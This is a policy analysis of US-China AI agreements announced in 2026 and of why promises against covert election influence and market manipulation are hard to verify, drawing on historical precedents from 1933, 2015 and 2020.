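After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments were due to hold their next exchange by November. The announced terms did not limit influence operations or market manipulation. The incident channel could still help if a forged report caused panic during a crisis, because officials could immediately ask the other government whether it was responsible.

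Four days after that announcement, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It doesn't cover states, and the reported commitments concern how the companies govern themselves, not how anyone uses AI on voters or investors. An auditor could test whether an assistant's answers favour a political party, but the reported terms don't call for it.

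### Why a ban on covert influence is hard to check

The United States obtained such a promise in 1933, when it recognised the Soviet Union. The Soviet foreign minister, Maxim Litvinov, pledged that his government would not interfere in American internal affairs and would restrain organisations under its control. Two years later Washington protested that the Communist International, meeting in Moscow, had broken the pledge. Moscow answered that it wasn't responsible for the Communist International.

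A modern government that uses a contractor has the same excuse, as the disputes over GoLaxy and the Pentagon-linked news sites show. Intelligence agencies sometimes have better evidence, but publishing it can reveal how they got it. A third country could also imitate one side's methods to wreck the agreement.

An agreement that required both proof and attribution would catch few violations at first. Suppose investigators find 30% of operations and can convincingly trace half of those. Each operation has a 15% chance of public attribution, so a state that runs four has a 48% chance of being caught at least once, if the chances are independent. That might deter a government that valued the agreement, but not one that expected a friendly party to win a close election next month.

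The parties would also have to agree on what counts as interference. Russian and Chinese officials often treat foreign criticism and support for activists as interference, while Western governments regard these as ordinary speech. In September 2020 Vladimir Putin proposed that Russia and the United States exchange guarantees not to interfere in each other's elections. American agencies had concluded that Russia interfered in 2016, which Moscow denied, so Washington had reason to doubt a Russian guarantee and would have had little means of checking it.

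A narrower promise would be easier to monitor. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi agreed that their governments would not steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain. The security company FireEye, which investigates break-ins for its clients, later reported a sharp fall in attacks by Chinese groups. The fall had begun in 2014, so the agreement may not have caused it, and in 2018 American officials accused China of continuing such hacking. Still, a private company could observe relevant activity without inspecting government buildings. Platforms and AI companies could similarly monitor an agreement against, for example, fake accounts that impersonate another country's citizens during an election campaign, though they would miss operators using downloaded models.

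Financial markets may offer more common ground, because governments hold each other's bonds and a panic can spread back to the country that started it. In 2017 researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace proposed that the G20, a group of large economies, agree not to corrupt financial institutions' data. Such an agreement would cover a hacker who altered a bank's records, but not false rumours about the bank's solvency.
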